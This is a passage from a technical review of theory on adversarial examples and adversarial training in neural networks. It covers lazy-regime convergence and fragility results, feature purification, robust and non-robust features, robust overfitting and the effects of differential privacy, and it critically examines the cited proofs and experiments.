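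Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, attribute adversarial examples to the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90 per cent confidence. For a fragile CIFAR-10 network, this set has an effective dimension of about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for the real images of one class. They argue that the set fills so much of the space that every image lies close to it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy.

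The correlation may partly reflect the sampling method, which starts from random noise and changes it until the network becomes confident. In a fragile network a small change is enough, so the samples keep nearly all the dimensions of the noise. High dimension also does not by itself imply fragility. If a network trained on a subspace has no leftover weights, its output does not depend on the perpendicular directions. The set of inputs it assigns to a class then extends without limit in all of those directions, yet no perturbation along them can change the predicted class.

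## Well-separated data and very wide networks: what adversarial training guarantees

Adversarial training of a very wide network provably reaches a low robust training loss on almost any dataset whose inputs are far enough apart. Another proof shows that wide networks whose weights barely change during training are fragile on every dataset. Both results are correct, but they differ in how much of the network's initial random output remains after training.

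In this section, inputs have norm 1 unless stated otherwise, n is the number of training examples, and m is the number of neurons in a layer.

### Almost convex near the initial weights

A very wide network is nearly linear in its weights near initialization, so a convex loss on its output is nearly convex in the weights there. Adversarial training complicates this because the perturbations depend on the weights. A tiny change in the weights may make the attack algorithm jump from one perturbation to another, which makes the loss discontinuous.

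Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, get around this by treating training as a repeated game. In each round the attacker perturbs the examples, which fixes a loss function, and the learner takes one gradient step on it. If these loss functions are convex, a standard result says that the learner's average loss over T rounds exceeds that of any fixed weights W* by at most

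‖W₀ − W*‖²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2,

where W₀ is the initial weights, η the learning rate and G the largest gradient length. The attacker chose the perturbations to hurt the current weights, so they cannot hurt W* more than the worst perturbations against W* would. In at least one round, the training loss is therefore no higher than the robust loss of W* plus this error. With the best learning rate, the error falls below ε after about (‖W₀ − W*‖·G/ε)² rounds.

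For a ReLU network with H trained layers, Gao and colleagues let each layer's weights move at most R/√m, and project them back if they go further. The width must be at least of order R⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷ and at least of order d², and training takes on the order of R²H²/ε² steps. With two layers and a smooth activation, the projection is unnecessary.

This only guarantees a loss close to the lowest achievable with weights near their initial values. To show that this lowest loss is small, the paper assumes that the kernel class, the set of functions that the neural tangent kernel can express, contains robust classifiers. Specifically, for any chosen error, the class must contain a classifier whose output is within that error of the correct label at every allowed perturbation of every training input. A wide enough two-layer network can then approximate that classifier while its weights stay near their initial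 values.

For a squared ReLU activation, the paper proves this assumption under a mild condition on the data. But functions in d dimensions can be exponentially hard to express with such a kernel, and the required width is of order 1/ε^(d+1), ignoring logarithms and a factor that depends on the data. For images of 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, that is 10⁷⁸⁵ neurons.

### Polynomial width for well-separated inputs

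In *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020) remove the exponential dependence on d. They assume that any two training inputs are at least δ apart and that perturbations have length at most ρ, with ρ < δ/2. They train only the input weights of a two-layer ReLU network. If the width is at least a certain polynomial in d and (n/ε)^(1/γ), where γ = δ(δ − 2ρ), adversarial training without projection reaches a loss of ε within order R²/ε² steps. Here R is also polynomial in (n/ε)^(1/γ).

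The proof constructs a robust function directly:

f(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ q(xᵢ·x),

where q is a polynomial that approximates a step. If x is a perturbed version of xᵢ, then xᵢ·x is at least 1 − ρ²/2, and q should be close to 1. If x is a perturbed version of any other training input, xᵢ·x is at most 1 − (δ − ρ)²/2, and q should be close to 0. The gap between these two thresholds is γ/2. A narrower gap requires a steeper polynomial, and a degree of (24/γ)·ln(48n/ε) is enough. A network close to its initial weights can approximate f by combining many random ReLU neurons.

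The network must also stay close to its linear approximation at every point the attacker might choose. Earlier proofs showed this for one input at a time, with some probability of failure. Extending them to all inputs means adding up that probability over a fine grid, and the total was small only if the width m was exponential in d. Zhang and colleagues reduce the failure probability at each input to order e^(−m^(1/3)), so polynomial width is enough.

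Polynomial width can still be enormous. For random inputs in high dimension, the paper's setting gives δ of about 1.22, so with ρ = 0.05, γ is about 1.38. For 50,000 examples and ε = 0.1, the polynomial's degree is then about 296. The proof's bound on its coefficients has more than 500 digits, and the proof requires a width even larger than that bound.

A network needs some extra capacity to be able to fit any well-separated data robustly. Gao and colleagues measure capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. If a class can fit any n inputs that are more than 2δ apart, with any labels, and withstand perturbations of size δ, its VC dimension must be at least of order nd. Order n log n is enough to fit the inputs without robustness.

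The proof uses n/2 groups of d tightly packed points. For any labelling of the points in a group, one ball of radius δ can cover the positive points and a second, disjoint ball can cover the negative ones. A class that can give any labels to n such balls can therefore give any labels to all nd/2 points.

### What the guarantees leave out

Neither convergence theorem covers new inputs. The function f in the proof by Zhang and colleagues stores every training example separately and is close to zero on inputs far from all of them. The theorem places no condition on how the labels relate to the inputs, so it also holds for random labels, for which no classifier can beat chance on new inputs.

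The guarantees also cover only the attack used in training. An attack that leaves every input unchanged satisfies the assumptions, and for it the theorems show only that standard training fits the data. If the attack always finds the worst perturbation, the theorems guarantee robustness at the training inputs.

Finally, the bound applies to the best step of the run. The last step could have a higher loss.

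### Lazy networks are fragile on every dataset

*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) extends the results on random networks to networks that stay close to their initial weights. The network has the same form as in Melamed and colleagues, with no biases and output weights fixed at ±1/√m. Each input weight starts as a Gaussian of variance 1, so each neuron's weight vector has an initial length of about √d. Training may move this vector by at most C₀/√m, where C₀ is a constant.

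The result requires a width between order d^2.4 and order e^(d^0.24). For any fixed input, with high probability over the initial weights, one gradient step of length order 1/√d on the input flips the answer of every network within this range of movement. For any distribution of inputs on the unit sphere, the robust error against perturbations of about this size is at least 90 per cent. This holds for every training method that keeps the weights within the range, including adversarial training.

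As in the proofs for random networks, the output starts small, around 0.7 in size, while its gradient with respect to the input has length about √(d/2). Moving every neuron by C₀/√m changes the output by at most C₀. It changes the gradient by much less than √d, partly because only about √m neurons switch on or off. The trained network therefore still behaves like a random one, and an input change of order 1/√d flips the output's sign.

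If we set the constants to 1, no width is allowed until d reaches about 3 million. But the experiments show the same behaviour in far lower dimensions. Wang and colleagues trained networks to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 in MNIST, at resolutions from 25 to 784 pixels. All had test errors below 1 per cent, and the perturbation needed to change a network's answer shrank like 1/√d as the resolution rose.

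A second experiment used adversarial training with 1,000 neurons and C₀ = 10, projecting the weights back whenever a neuron moved too far. Robust accuracy fell sharply to zero once perturbations exceeded about 5/√d.

A rough calculation explains this threshold. About half the neurons are active on an input, so training can raise that input's correct-class output by at most about C₀/2. The initial gradient has length √(d/2), so an attacker who follows it can undo this increase with a step of about 0.7C₀/√d, which is 7/√d for C₀ = 10.

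The same calculation suggests that lazy networks become robust if C₀ is of order √d instead of constant. Each neuron then moves about √(d/m), which in a wide network is still tiny compared with its initial length of √d. In the experiments with 784 pixels and perturbations of size 0.2, adversarial training produced fully robust networks once neurons could move slightly further than 25/√m. With 1,000 neurons, 25/√m is about 0.8, or 3 per cent of a neuron's initial length.

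### How both sets of theorems can hold

Most of the differences between the theorems do not explain why one network is robust and the other fragile. Wang and colleagues make no assumption about the labels or the distances between inputs, so their theorem covers well-separated data too. Their perturbations are smaller than a constant ρ when d is large, which makes the apparent conflict worse. Both theorems can apply to networks of the same width. Wang and colleagues note that Gao and colleagues bound only the error on the training set, but the theorem of Wang and colleagues also covers training inputs, because it holds for any input fixed before the weights are drawn.

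What matters is the size of the initial random function compared with what the network learns. We can put the networks on a common scale by starting every weight as a Gaussian of variance 1 and dividing the sum over neurons by some power of m. If the learned output is of order 1, the other quantities have the following orders of magnitude:

| Setting | Sum divided by | Movement of each neuron | Initial output |
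|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | √m | m^(−1/2) | 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | m^(5/6) | m^(−1/6) | m^(−1/3) |
| Mean-field limit | m | 1 | m^(−1/2) |

A larger divisor shrinks the initial output and means the neurons have to move further to produce a learned output of the same size. The initial function's gradient with respect to the input is about √d times its output, and this gradient is what makes the other network fragile. In Zhang and colleagues' network, it is of order √d/m^(1/3), which becomes negligible once the width m is much larger than d^1.5.

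On this scale, Zhang and colleagues allow each neuron to move R/m^(1/6), compared with C₀/√m in the fragility theorem. Their proof works for divisors m^(1/2+c) with any constant 0 < c ≤ 1/3, so it does not cover the fragility theorem's case, c = 0.

The two-layer network of Gao and colleagues divides its output by √m, and its neurons can reach a robust solution by each moving a distance of only order 1/√m. But the neurons start in pairs with the same input weights and opposite output weights, so the initial output is zero at every input, and so is its gradient with respect to the input. Wang and colleagues say this pairing may be an unimportant difference, and suggest that the assumption of a robust classifier in the kernel class may be false.

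A simple example shows why the pairing matters. Suppose the two classes cluster around u and −u, where u is a unit vector, and we move each neuron by C₀/√m along u or −u, according to the sign of its output weight. A wide paired network then computes approximately (C₀/2)(u·x), so flipping its answer at u takes a perturbation of length about 1. Without pairing, the network's output still includes the initial random function after the same movement, and a perturbation of order C₀/√d is enough to flip the answer.

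For more complicated data, the radius R in the paired network can also grow exponentially with d, whereas C₀ does not depend on d. For the squared ReLU, the kernel class provably contains a robust classifier, so this does not have to be assumed.

### Random features and tangent kernels

Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, compare two models that standard training fits to the data exactly. They measure a model's sensitivity as the norm of the input times the norm of the output's gradient with respect to the input. If this product stays bounded as the dimension grows, then to first order, changing the output noticeably requires a perturbation comparable in norm to the input.

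In a random-features model, the first layer keeps its random weights and training adjusts only the output weights. For n examples with noisy labels and a broad class of smooth activations, the sensitivity is at least of order n^(1/6), however many neurons the model has. Multiplying n by a million multiplies this bound by only ten. The proof requires n to be smaller than about d^1.5.

The tangent-kernel model instead trains the linear approximation of a two-layer network around its initial weights. Bombari and colleagues pair the neurons so that the initial output is zero, and assume an even activation, such as the square. If n is at most of order m, the sensitivity is at most of order √(nd/P), up to logarithms, where P is the number of parameters, so it stays bounded once P exceeds nd by a logarithmic factor. This matches an earlier theorem by Bubeck and Sellke that any model needs about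 nd parameters to fit noisy data smoothly.

The proof also limits the width to order d, so it guarantees robustness only when the model has fewer training examples than input dimensions, up to constants and logarithms. With an even activation, the model gives x and −x the same output. Even if its sensitivity is low, it therefore cannot learn to separate clusters around u and −u, the easiest case for a linear classifier.

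In *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, Dohmatob and Bietti (2022) assume infinitely many examples to remove the effects of limited data and label noise. The inputs are Gaussian and the target is a quadratic function. They measure test error relative to the error of always predicting zero, and sensitivity as the network's mean squared gradient relative to the target's.

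In large networks with quadratic activations trained by stochastic gradient descent, the relative error and relative sensitivity add up to 1. The same is true of very wide random-features models, and of tangent-kernel models for the simplest quadratic target. The trained network is never more sensitive than the target, so this trade-off does not mean that accurate networks are fragile in the usual sense. Reducing the network's sensitivity further means learning less of the target.

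Dohmatob and Bietti also conclude that when a lazy network starts from a non-zero output, its test error stays the same but its sensitivity rises by the initial network's sensitivity. This seems wrong for an exact fit. With a quadratic activation, the tangent features can reproduce the initial function, so the best fit to infinite data cancels both that function and its gradient. The initial function can harm robustness when training fails to remove it, as in the networks of Wang and colleagues, whose neurons cannot move far enough.

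With limited, noisy data, the stopping time matters as well. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* studies standard training in a regression problem where the target has s degrees of smoothness and an attacker can move each new input by up to r. The lowest worst-case squared error that any method can guarantee is of order

r^(2·min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

The first term reflects how much the target can change within distance r, and more data cannot reduce it. A tangent-kernel network reaches this rate if training stops early, but its error under attack diverges if training continues until the network fits the noisy labels exactly.

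A "spiky" kernel can fit each noisy label with a narrow spike and still predict accurately on average, but the paper proves that its error under attack becomes infinite after a finite training time. The paper also cites a 2025 proof by Fu and Wang that prolonged adversarial training eventually makes lazy networks less robust, so adversarial training may still need to be stopped early.

### Beyond the lazy regime

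In the mean-field limit, the last row of the table, each neuron moves by a constant amount. The initial function disappears as the width grows, so it cannot cause the fragility that Wang and colleagues describe. But the convergence proofs no longer apply, because many neurons switch on or off during training and the loss is no longer nearly convex in the weights. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) also avoids the lazy approximation, by studying the exact dynamics of stochastic gradient descent in high dimensions.

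In practice, low robust training loss often fails to carry over to new images. Robust accuracy on test images tends to peak partway through adversarial training and then decline, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace this decline to training images that a given architecture cannot learn robustly. They trained 60 networks of each of four architectures, using six forms of adversarial training, and examined each network at its peak robust accuracy. All 60 networks of the small MobileNet-V2 architecture misclassified the same 8,979 training images, compared with 1,559 for the much larger WRN-34-10.

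Lee and Chung study a two-layer network that cannot represent the robust feature in some of its training examples. The network is trained to match the predictions of a second network, the teacher. If the teacher is confident on the examples whose robust feature the network cannot represent, the network can fit them only by memorising their random noise. Lee and Chung prove that this memorised noise eventually outweighs the robust feature the network has learned, which makes the network fragile on new inputs. A teacher that is uncertain about those examples prevents this.

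## Data built from hidden features: when adversarial training changes what is learned

In a lazy network, adversarial training can only reweight features that are fixed at the start. Two papers instead study networks that learn their features, and compare the weights that standard and adversarial training produce. In both papers, each input combines hidden features, which are directions in input space that the network has to learn.

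### Inputs made of a few features

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, use sparse coding, a common model of images, text and speech. An input is

x = Mz + ξ.

The features are the columns of the d × d matrix M. They have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The vector z lists how strongly each feature is present. Only about k of its d entries are non-zero, with k below √d. A typical non-zero entry has size 1/√k, so Mz has length about 1. The label is the sign of w*·z, where every entry of w* has size around 1. The noise ξ may be longer than Mz.

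The paper's main theorem sets k = d^0.36, which is about 28 for d = 10,000. Without noise, a linear classifier that computes w*·z labels every input correctly, and its output typically has magnitude about 1. But the output depends on all 10,000 features, so an attacker can change it by 1 by moving each feature only 0.0001. That perturbation has length 0.01, or 1/√d in general.

A better classifier ignores every feature weaker than 1/(2√k). Only the 28 active features then matter, and an attacker needs a perturbation of order 1/√k, about 0.19. No classifier can do much better, because a perturbation of that length, spread over the active features, can change w*·z by 1 and so change the correct label. A ReLU network can represent this classifier with one neuron per feature and a negative bias that keeps the neuron's output at zero when its feature is absent.

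### A little of every feature in each neuron

Standard training comes close to that network. Among slightly more than d random neurons, every feature has at least one that starts unusually well aligned with it. The biases grow more negative on a fixed schedule, so such a neuron soon responds mainly to inputs that contain its feature, and grows along it. At the end of training, many neurons have roughly the form

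w ≈ Mⱼ + (k/d) Σ w*ᵢMᵢ, summed over all the other features i.

Allen-Zhu and Li call the sum a dense mixture. Informally, the factor k/d comes from how often each feature appears. Each gradient step adds the label times the input, averaged over the examples that activate the neuron. The label is slightly correlated with every feature present in an input. Feature j is present in nearly all the examples that activate the neuron, but any other given feature is present in only a fraction k/d of them, so it receives about k/d times as much weight as feature j.

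For d = 10,000, that weight is about 0.003. On an ordinary input, the mixture changes the neuron's pre-activation by about the same amount, compared with 0.19 from the neuron's own feature, so removing the mixture would barely lower the standard training loss. But an attacker can perturb the input along all the features at once. A perturbation of length τ in the direction Mw* changes the mixture's contribution by kτ/√d in each of about k active neurons. These changes add up to k²τ/√d, which reaches 1 at τ = √d/k², or about 0.13.

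The theorem proves that standard training reaches nearly perfect accuracy on new inputs, but that a perturbation along Mw* still flips the answer on nearly all of them. This holds with unlimited data, with weight decay, and for any number of training steps between order d^1.01/η and d^(log d)/η, where η is the learning rate. Only the sign of the perturbation depends on the input. The perturbation's direction comes from the data, not the initial weights, so the same attack works on independently trained networks. Standard training would add the mixture even to a network that started with one pure feature per neuron.

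However, the perturbation radius at which standard training fails is not much smaller than the radius at which adversarial training succeeds. With all constants set to 1, the two radii are 0.13 and 0.19, and their ratio grows only like d^0.04. In the theorem itself, they are 1/k^(0.5+10c) and 1/k^(0.5+c), where c is a small constant. The gap is wider for ℓ∞ perturbations, provided each feature involves few input coordinates. Standard training then fails at about 1/k² and adversarial training succeeds at about 1/k^1.75, or 0.0013 and 0.0029 for k = 28.

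### Removing the mixture

In the proof, adversarial training starts from the weights that standard training produced. The attack, the fast gradient method, takes a single step of length τ in the direction that lowers the correct-class output fastest. Most of that step lies along the dense direction, because the mixtures in all active neurons point the same way. Training on the perturbed input therefore subtracts some of the mixture from each active neuron. In the example with d = 10,000, an unperturbed input adds about 0.01 along the dense direction, while an attack of length 0.15 subtracts roughly ten times as much.

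After a number of steps on the order of k^(2+c)/η, the network withstands nearly every perturbation of size τ on new inputs, including those that the fast gradient method would not find. If training uses a weaker attack, the theorem guarantees robustness only against that attack. The squared change in the weights is a vanishing fraction of their squared norm, which is why Allen-Zhu and Li say that the features are purified instead of replaced.

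A network has to learn its features to gain this robustness. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that no function in the tangent-kernel class of their network, with polynomially many neurons, does much better than guessing under ℓ∞ perturbations of size 1/k^100, even when M is the identity and there is no noise. The same is true of polynomials of any constant degree. These functions cannot zero out small signals as a biased ReLU neuron does. The bound is extremely asymptotic, because even with k = 2, a perturbation of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ per coordinate can fool a linear classifier only if d is around 10³⁰. It does not contradict the lazy-regime guarantees of Gao and colleagues, who need exponential width to find a robust kernel classifier, or of Zhang and colleagues, who cover only the training inputs.

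Experiments on CIFAR-10 support several parts of this account. The proof starts adversarial training from standard-trained weights, but starting from random weights works about as well in practice. Against ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255, a ResNet-34 reached 46.0 per cent robust accuracy from standard-trained weights and 45.7 per cent from random ones. With standard training alone, its robust accuracy was zero.

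In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li took an adversarially trained ResNet-34, froze its lower layers, and retrained the rest from random weights, first with standard training, then with adversarial training. After the standard phase, robust accuracy was zero despite the robust lower layers. The adversarial phase raised it above 42 per cent, while most neurons kept nearly the same direction. Reconstructing images also took fewer adversarially trained features than standard ones, as one would expect if adversarial training had removed the mixtures.

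*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports a more drastic change: in its experiments, adversarially trained models dropped non-robust features altogether. Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The paper's hypothesis, which it does not prove, is that non-robust features raise the adversarial loss whenever an attack flips them and also interfere with the features the model keeps.

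### Two kinds of feature compete

In the data that Li and Li study, each class has one robust and one non-robust feature, and all features lie along separate coordinates. The robust feature appears in a few of an input's P patches with strength α, and the non-robust feature appears in the rest with a lower strength β. In a picture of a cat, the robust feature might be an ear, and the non-robust one a faint texture across the background. There are enough non-robust patches that the sum of β³ over them exceeds the sum of α³ over the robust patches. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget ε slightly above β can replace the non-robust feature in every patch with that of another class.

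The network applies the same filters to every patch and adds up their responses. Its activation is a smoothed ReLU, which is cubic near zero and linear further out. Without noise, a filter for one class is approximately A times that class's robust feature plus B times its non-robust feature. While both coefficients are small, A grows at a rate proportional to A² times the sum of α³, and B at a rate proportional to B² times the sum of β³.

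In Li and Li's simulation, one patch has α = 2 and fifteen have β = 1, so the norm of an input without noise is about 4.4 and the two sums are 8 and 15. If A and B both start at 0.01, A has reached 0.021 when B reaches 1. By then the network has fitted the data, so the gradient shrinks and A stays small. A would have reached 1 first if it had started about 1.9 times as large as B. But with many filters per class, the largest starting values of the two coefficients are nearly equal.

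Li and Li prove that standard training produces a network with high accuracy on new inputs and almost no robust accuracy. As in the sparse-coding theorem, the successful attack does not depend on the trained network.

### How the attack step changes the winner

Adversarial training here starts from random weights. Before each weight update, it takes one gradient step on the input to lower the correct-class output, and clips the step at ε. The size of the step depends on how much the network already relies on each feature, so at first the perturbation is negligible and B leads as before. As B grows, the step removes more of the non-robust feature from the training examples, until none is left to make B grow.

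With one filter per class and the simulation's values (ε = 1.2 and an input step size of 1,000), B stalls just below 0.1. The attack can remove at most 1.2 of the robust feature's strength of 2, so A keeps growing at a rate of at least 0.4³, or 6.4 per cent, of its usual rate. If the slope of the loss stays constant, A takes about six times as long to reach 1 as B did in standard training. In Li and Li's full simulation, the non-robust feature led until around epoch 150, and the robust feature and robust accuracy began to rise only then.

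Their theorem also includes the claim that the resulting network withstands every perturbation of size ε, but this does not seem to follow from the conditions on the data. An attacker can add another class's robust feature to every patch, including those that contained no robust feature. In the example, this adds 1.2 in each of sixteen patches, while the correct class keeps only 0.8 in one. For a network of this form that relies on the robust features, the condition that lets B win the race also makes this attack succeed whenever ε is at least β. Biases could suppress these additions, as in the sparse-coding network, but only if ε is below α/2.

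The simulation allows perturbations above even that limit. Inputs of different classes differ by at most 2 in any coordinate, apart from noise, so no classifier can withstand an ℓ∞ perturbation above 1. The rise in measured robust accuracy must therefore be partly due to a weak attack. This problem does not affect the explanation of which feature the network learns first.

Li and Li also measured feature learning on real images. For each image, they constructed another that had nearly the same internal representation in a reference network. They treated images built from a standard-trained reference as carrying non-robust features, and those built from an adversarially trained reference as carrying robust features. Accuracies, in per cent, were:

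| Dataset and training | Original images | Under attack | Non-robust features | Robust features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.6 | 0.0 | 88.1 | 44.6 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 99.4 | 94.4 | 39.5 | 69.2 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 95.7 | 0.0 | 91.8 | 61.3 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 86.3 | 45.1 | 10.9 | 67.9 |
| SVHN (house numbers), standard | 96.8 | 0.2 | 73.9 | 65.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers), adversarial | 92.0 | 58.6 | 35.5 | 77.0 |

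The ℓ∞ attacks had size 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other datasets. Part of the pattern follows from the method, which defines non-robust features as whatever a standard-trained network represents. In a separate, more direct test on CIFAR-10, Li and Li perturbed dog images to resemble cats in a reference network's representation. The perturbations fooled a different standard-trained network 80 per cent of the time when the reference was standard-trained and 10 per cent of the time when it was adversarially trained.

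### Purified features or different features?

The two theories differ on what adversarial training does. In the sparse-coding model, standard training has already found the right features, and adversarial training cleans them. In the patch model, standard training barely learns the robust feature, and adversarial training makes the network rely on it instead. The CIFAR-10 results fall between the two. Adversarial training cut accuracy on non-robust features from 91.8 to 10.9 per cent but raised accuracy on robust features only from 61.3 to 67.9, so the standard-trained network had already learned much of the robust features.

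Neither model is a case of feature averaging on clusters, where a neuron gives equal weight to every centre of its class. In the sparse-coding model, one feature dominates each neuron, and the lack of robustness comes from thousands of tiny additions to that feature.

The proofs also differ in their assumptions:

| | Sparse coding | Robust and non-robust patches |
|---|---|---|
| Width | slightly more than d neurons | a power of log d filters per class |
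| Standard deviation of initial weights | an inverse power of d | 1/√d |
| Start of adversarial training | standard-trained weights | random weights |
| Biases | follow a fixed schedule | none |
| Learning rate | at most an inverse power of d | at most an inverse power of d |
| Attack in training | one gradient step of length τ | one large gradient step, clipped at ε |
| Attack size | slightly below 1/√k | above β, well below α |

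The conditions on the patches cannot all hold literally. Li and Li keep the number of patches fixed while requiring α to be much larger than β. But if α is ten times β, the non-robust feature is learned first only when there are more than 1,000 non-robust patches for each robust one. The proof is best read as describing which feature is learned first when these ratios are moderate.

Adversarial training works in both models only if the attack is the right strength. Under a weak attack, the network can still use the dense mixture or the non-robust feature. An attack that is too strong also removes the robust feature, and the network may then fit the training set in another way.

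### Robust only on the training set

On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks can be robust on nearly all their training images. On test images, they typically reach more than 80 per cent accuracy without an attack but only about half under attack. The gap between robustness on training images and on test images is called robust overfitting. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023) explains how accuracy can carry over to new inputs when robustness does not.

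A classifier can be accurate on new inputs but robust only around its training examples. One way to build such a classifier is to start with an accurate but fragile one and assign the correct label throughout a ball of the attack's radius around every training example. For N examples in D dimensions, a ReLU network needs only about ND extra parameters to do this, up to logarithmic factors. For some distributions, a classifier that is also robust on new inputs can require exponentially many parameters.

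To show that training can end in a similar state, Li and Li return to patches. One patch contains the signal, a fixed unit vector multiplied by the label and a strength α. The other patches contain only Gaussian noise, which is perpendicular to the signal. The attack may change only the signal patch, but it can remove all of the signal except a fraction of about 1/√d. Training minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary and adversarial losses, and goes through three phases:

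1. The network learns the signal until its weight along it is about 1/α, enough to classify unperturbed inputs.
2. Learning of the signal almost stops, because the perturbed examples contain too little of it to produce a useful gradient.
3. The network memorises the noise in each training example, which the attack leaves intact, and so fits the perturbed examples too.

By the end of training, the error on unperturbed new inputs and the robust training error both tend to zero, but the robust error on new inputs is at least about 50 per cent. Memorised noise cannot help on a new input because that input has different noise.

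It is less clear that training causes the failure. If the signal can appear in different patches, two inputs of opposite classes may be only √2·α apart, since the noise is much shorter than the signal. No classifier can then withstand perturbations longer than about 0.71α, but the theorem allows perturbations of almost α. The simulation uses an attack exactly as long as the signal. Such an attack can erase the signal and leave no information about the label, so no classifier can exceed 50 per cent robust accuracy. The trained network reached 100 per cent on its 20 training examples and 17.5 per cent on new inputs.

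Li and Li varied network size in experiments on real images. Making a WideResNet ten times as wide raised robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images from 64.2 to 99.6 per cent. The gap between robust accuracy on training and test images stayed large at first and narrowed only for the largest networks. On MNIST, networks up to eight times the base size failed to fit the perturbed images and always predicted the same digit.

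In Lee and Chung's model, robust overfitting can occur even when the attack leaves most of the signal in place, if the network cannot represent the robust feature of some training examples. When every example is learnable, the gradients fade once the network has learned the feature, and its robust error on new inputs tends to zero. But a number of unlearnable examples between a constant and order log d is enough to change this. Their gradients persist, so the network memorises the noise in at least one of them. Its robust error then rises to about 50 per cent, even on new inputs whose feature it has learned, because an attacker can add the memorised noise pattern to any input.

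Both theories thus trace memorisation to training examples whose gradients remain large after the network has learned the robust feature. Lee and Chung tested this on CIFAR-10 by replacing up to 20 per cent of the learnable training images with images that their earlier networks had consistently failed to learn. Robust overfitting worsened as the share rose. Across five methods that train a network on a robust teacher's predictions, robust accuracy fell from its peak by an average of 7.2 percentage points when the teacher was confident about the unlearnable images, and by 0.5 points when it was uncertain.

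A different explanation involves features that several classes share. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, found that networks rely more and more on shared features until robust accuracy peaks, then shift towards features specific to one class. Models with only two classes and a single signal do not capture this shift.

### Noise added for privacy

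Training can also add random noise directly to the weights. Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. The usual method, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient to a maximum length C and adds Gaussian noise to every update. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) studies how DP-SGD affects a convolutional ReLU network on data where one patch contains a feature and the other contains noise.

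They argue that the added noise makes the network learn random directions unrelated to the class, which an attacker can exploit. If the noise has standard deviation σ, their bound on the loss under ℓp attacks of size ζ after T steps exceeds the bound for unperturbed inputs by a term of order

[TC/m + σ√(Td)/m + σ₀√d] · ζd^(1−1/p),

where m is the number of neurons per class and σ₀ is the scale of the initial weights. The middle term grows with the privacy noise. But this is only an upper limit on the loss, so it cannot establish that noise makes a network more fragile. Xu and Chen do prove a lower bound for unperturbed inputs, but not for attacked ones.

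They also attribute fragility to the growth of the weights, but scaling up all of their network's weights together leaves its predictions unchanged. Robust accuracy depends on the size of the random part of the weights relative to the learned part, as with the leftover initial weights in the subspace theorem of Melamed and colleagues. Longer training does not obviously improve that ratio, because for a fixed privacy guarantee the noise per step must grow like √T. The accumulated noise then grows in proportion to T, which is also the fastest the sum of the clipped gradients can grow.

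In Xu and Chen's synthetic experiment, more noise raised the loss under attack for some classes and groups of examples. In their experiment on real images, they padded each image and shrank it back to its original size. As the padding rose from zero to 75 per cent, accuracy under attack on MNIST fell from 95 to 1 per cent, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 97 to 86 per cent. All these networks used private training, so the comparison measures the effect of padding, not of privacy noise. Grey borders had a similar effect in Haldar and colleagues' experiment, which used no privacy noise.

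Direct comparisons between private and ordinary training disagree. *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2020) found that private networks lost accuracy faster under attack, and that more noise or tighter clipping made the loss worse. *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (2022) found that the result depends on tuning the clipping threshold and the learning rate together. On CIFAR-10, a well-tuned private network reached 81.0 per cent robust accuracy, compared with 79.6 per cent for the most robust network from ordinary training. However, its accuracy on unperturbed images was lower, at 89.9 against 94.3 per cent.

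Noise in the updates can even improve accuracy on inputs without adversarial perturbations. In simulations for *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (2025), a two-layer convolutional network trained on very noisy patches reached 95 per cent test accuracy with privacy noise and 75 per cent without it. The noise in the test inputs was random, so the simulations did not measure either network's robustness to attack.

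## Distributions on which every learner, or every fast one, fails

In Li and Li's simulation of robust overfitting, the attack could erase the whole signal, so gradient descent did not cause the low robust accuracy. Gradient descent is also not the cause when no boundary can separate the classes robustly, when there are too few examples, when the network has too few parameters, or when finding the robust classifier takes too much computation.

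### Accuracy and robustness in conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes data on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The labels y = ±1 are equally likely. The first coordinate of an input equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of the other d coordinates is Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1. For d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a typical input has norm 100. One Gaussian coordinate barely predicts the label, but the average of all 10,000 predicts it correctly 99.9 per cent of the time.

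An ℓ∞ attack of size 2η, or 0.06, moves the mean of every weak coordinate from ηy to −ηy, the mean for the opposite class. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with ordinary error δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p), or 19δ, under this attack. A classifier with 99 per cent ordinary accuracy therefore has at most 19 per cent robust accuracy.

The proof compares attacked inputs of class +1 with unperturbed inputs of class −1. In both groups the weak coordinates have mean −η, but the first coordinate is +1 for 95 per cent of the attacked inputs and 5 per cent of the unperturbed ones. If a classifier outputs +1 when the first coordinate is +1 and the weak coordinates have mean −η, it classifies the attacked inputs correctly and the unperturbed ones incorrectly. This combination is 19 times as common among the attacked inputs, so robust accuracy is at most 19 times the ordinary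 error rate.

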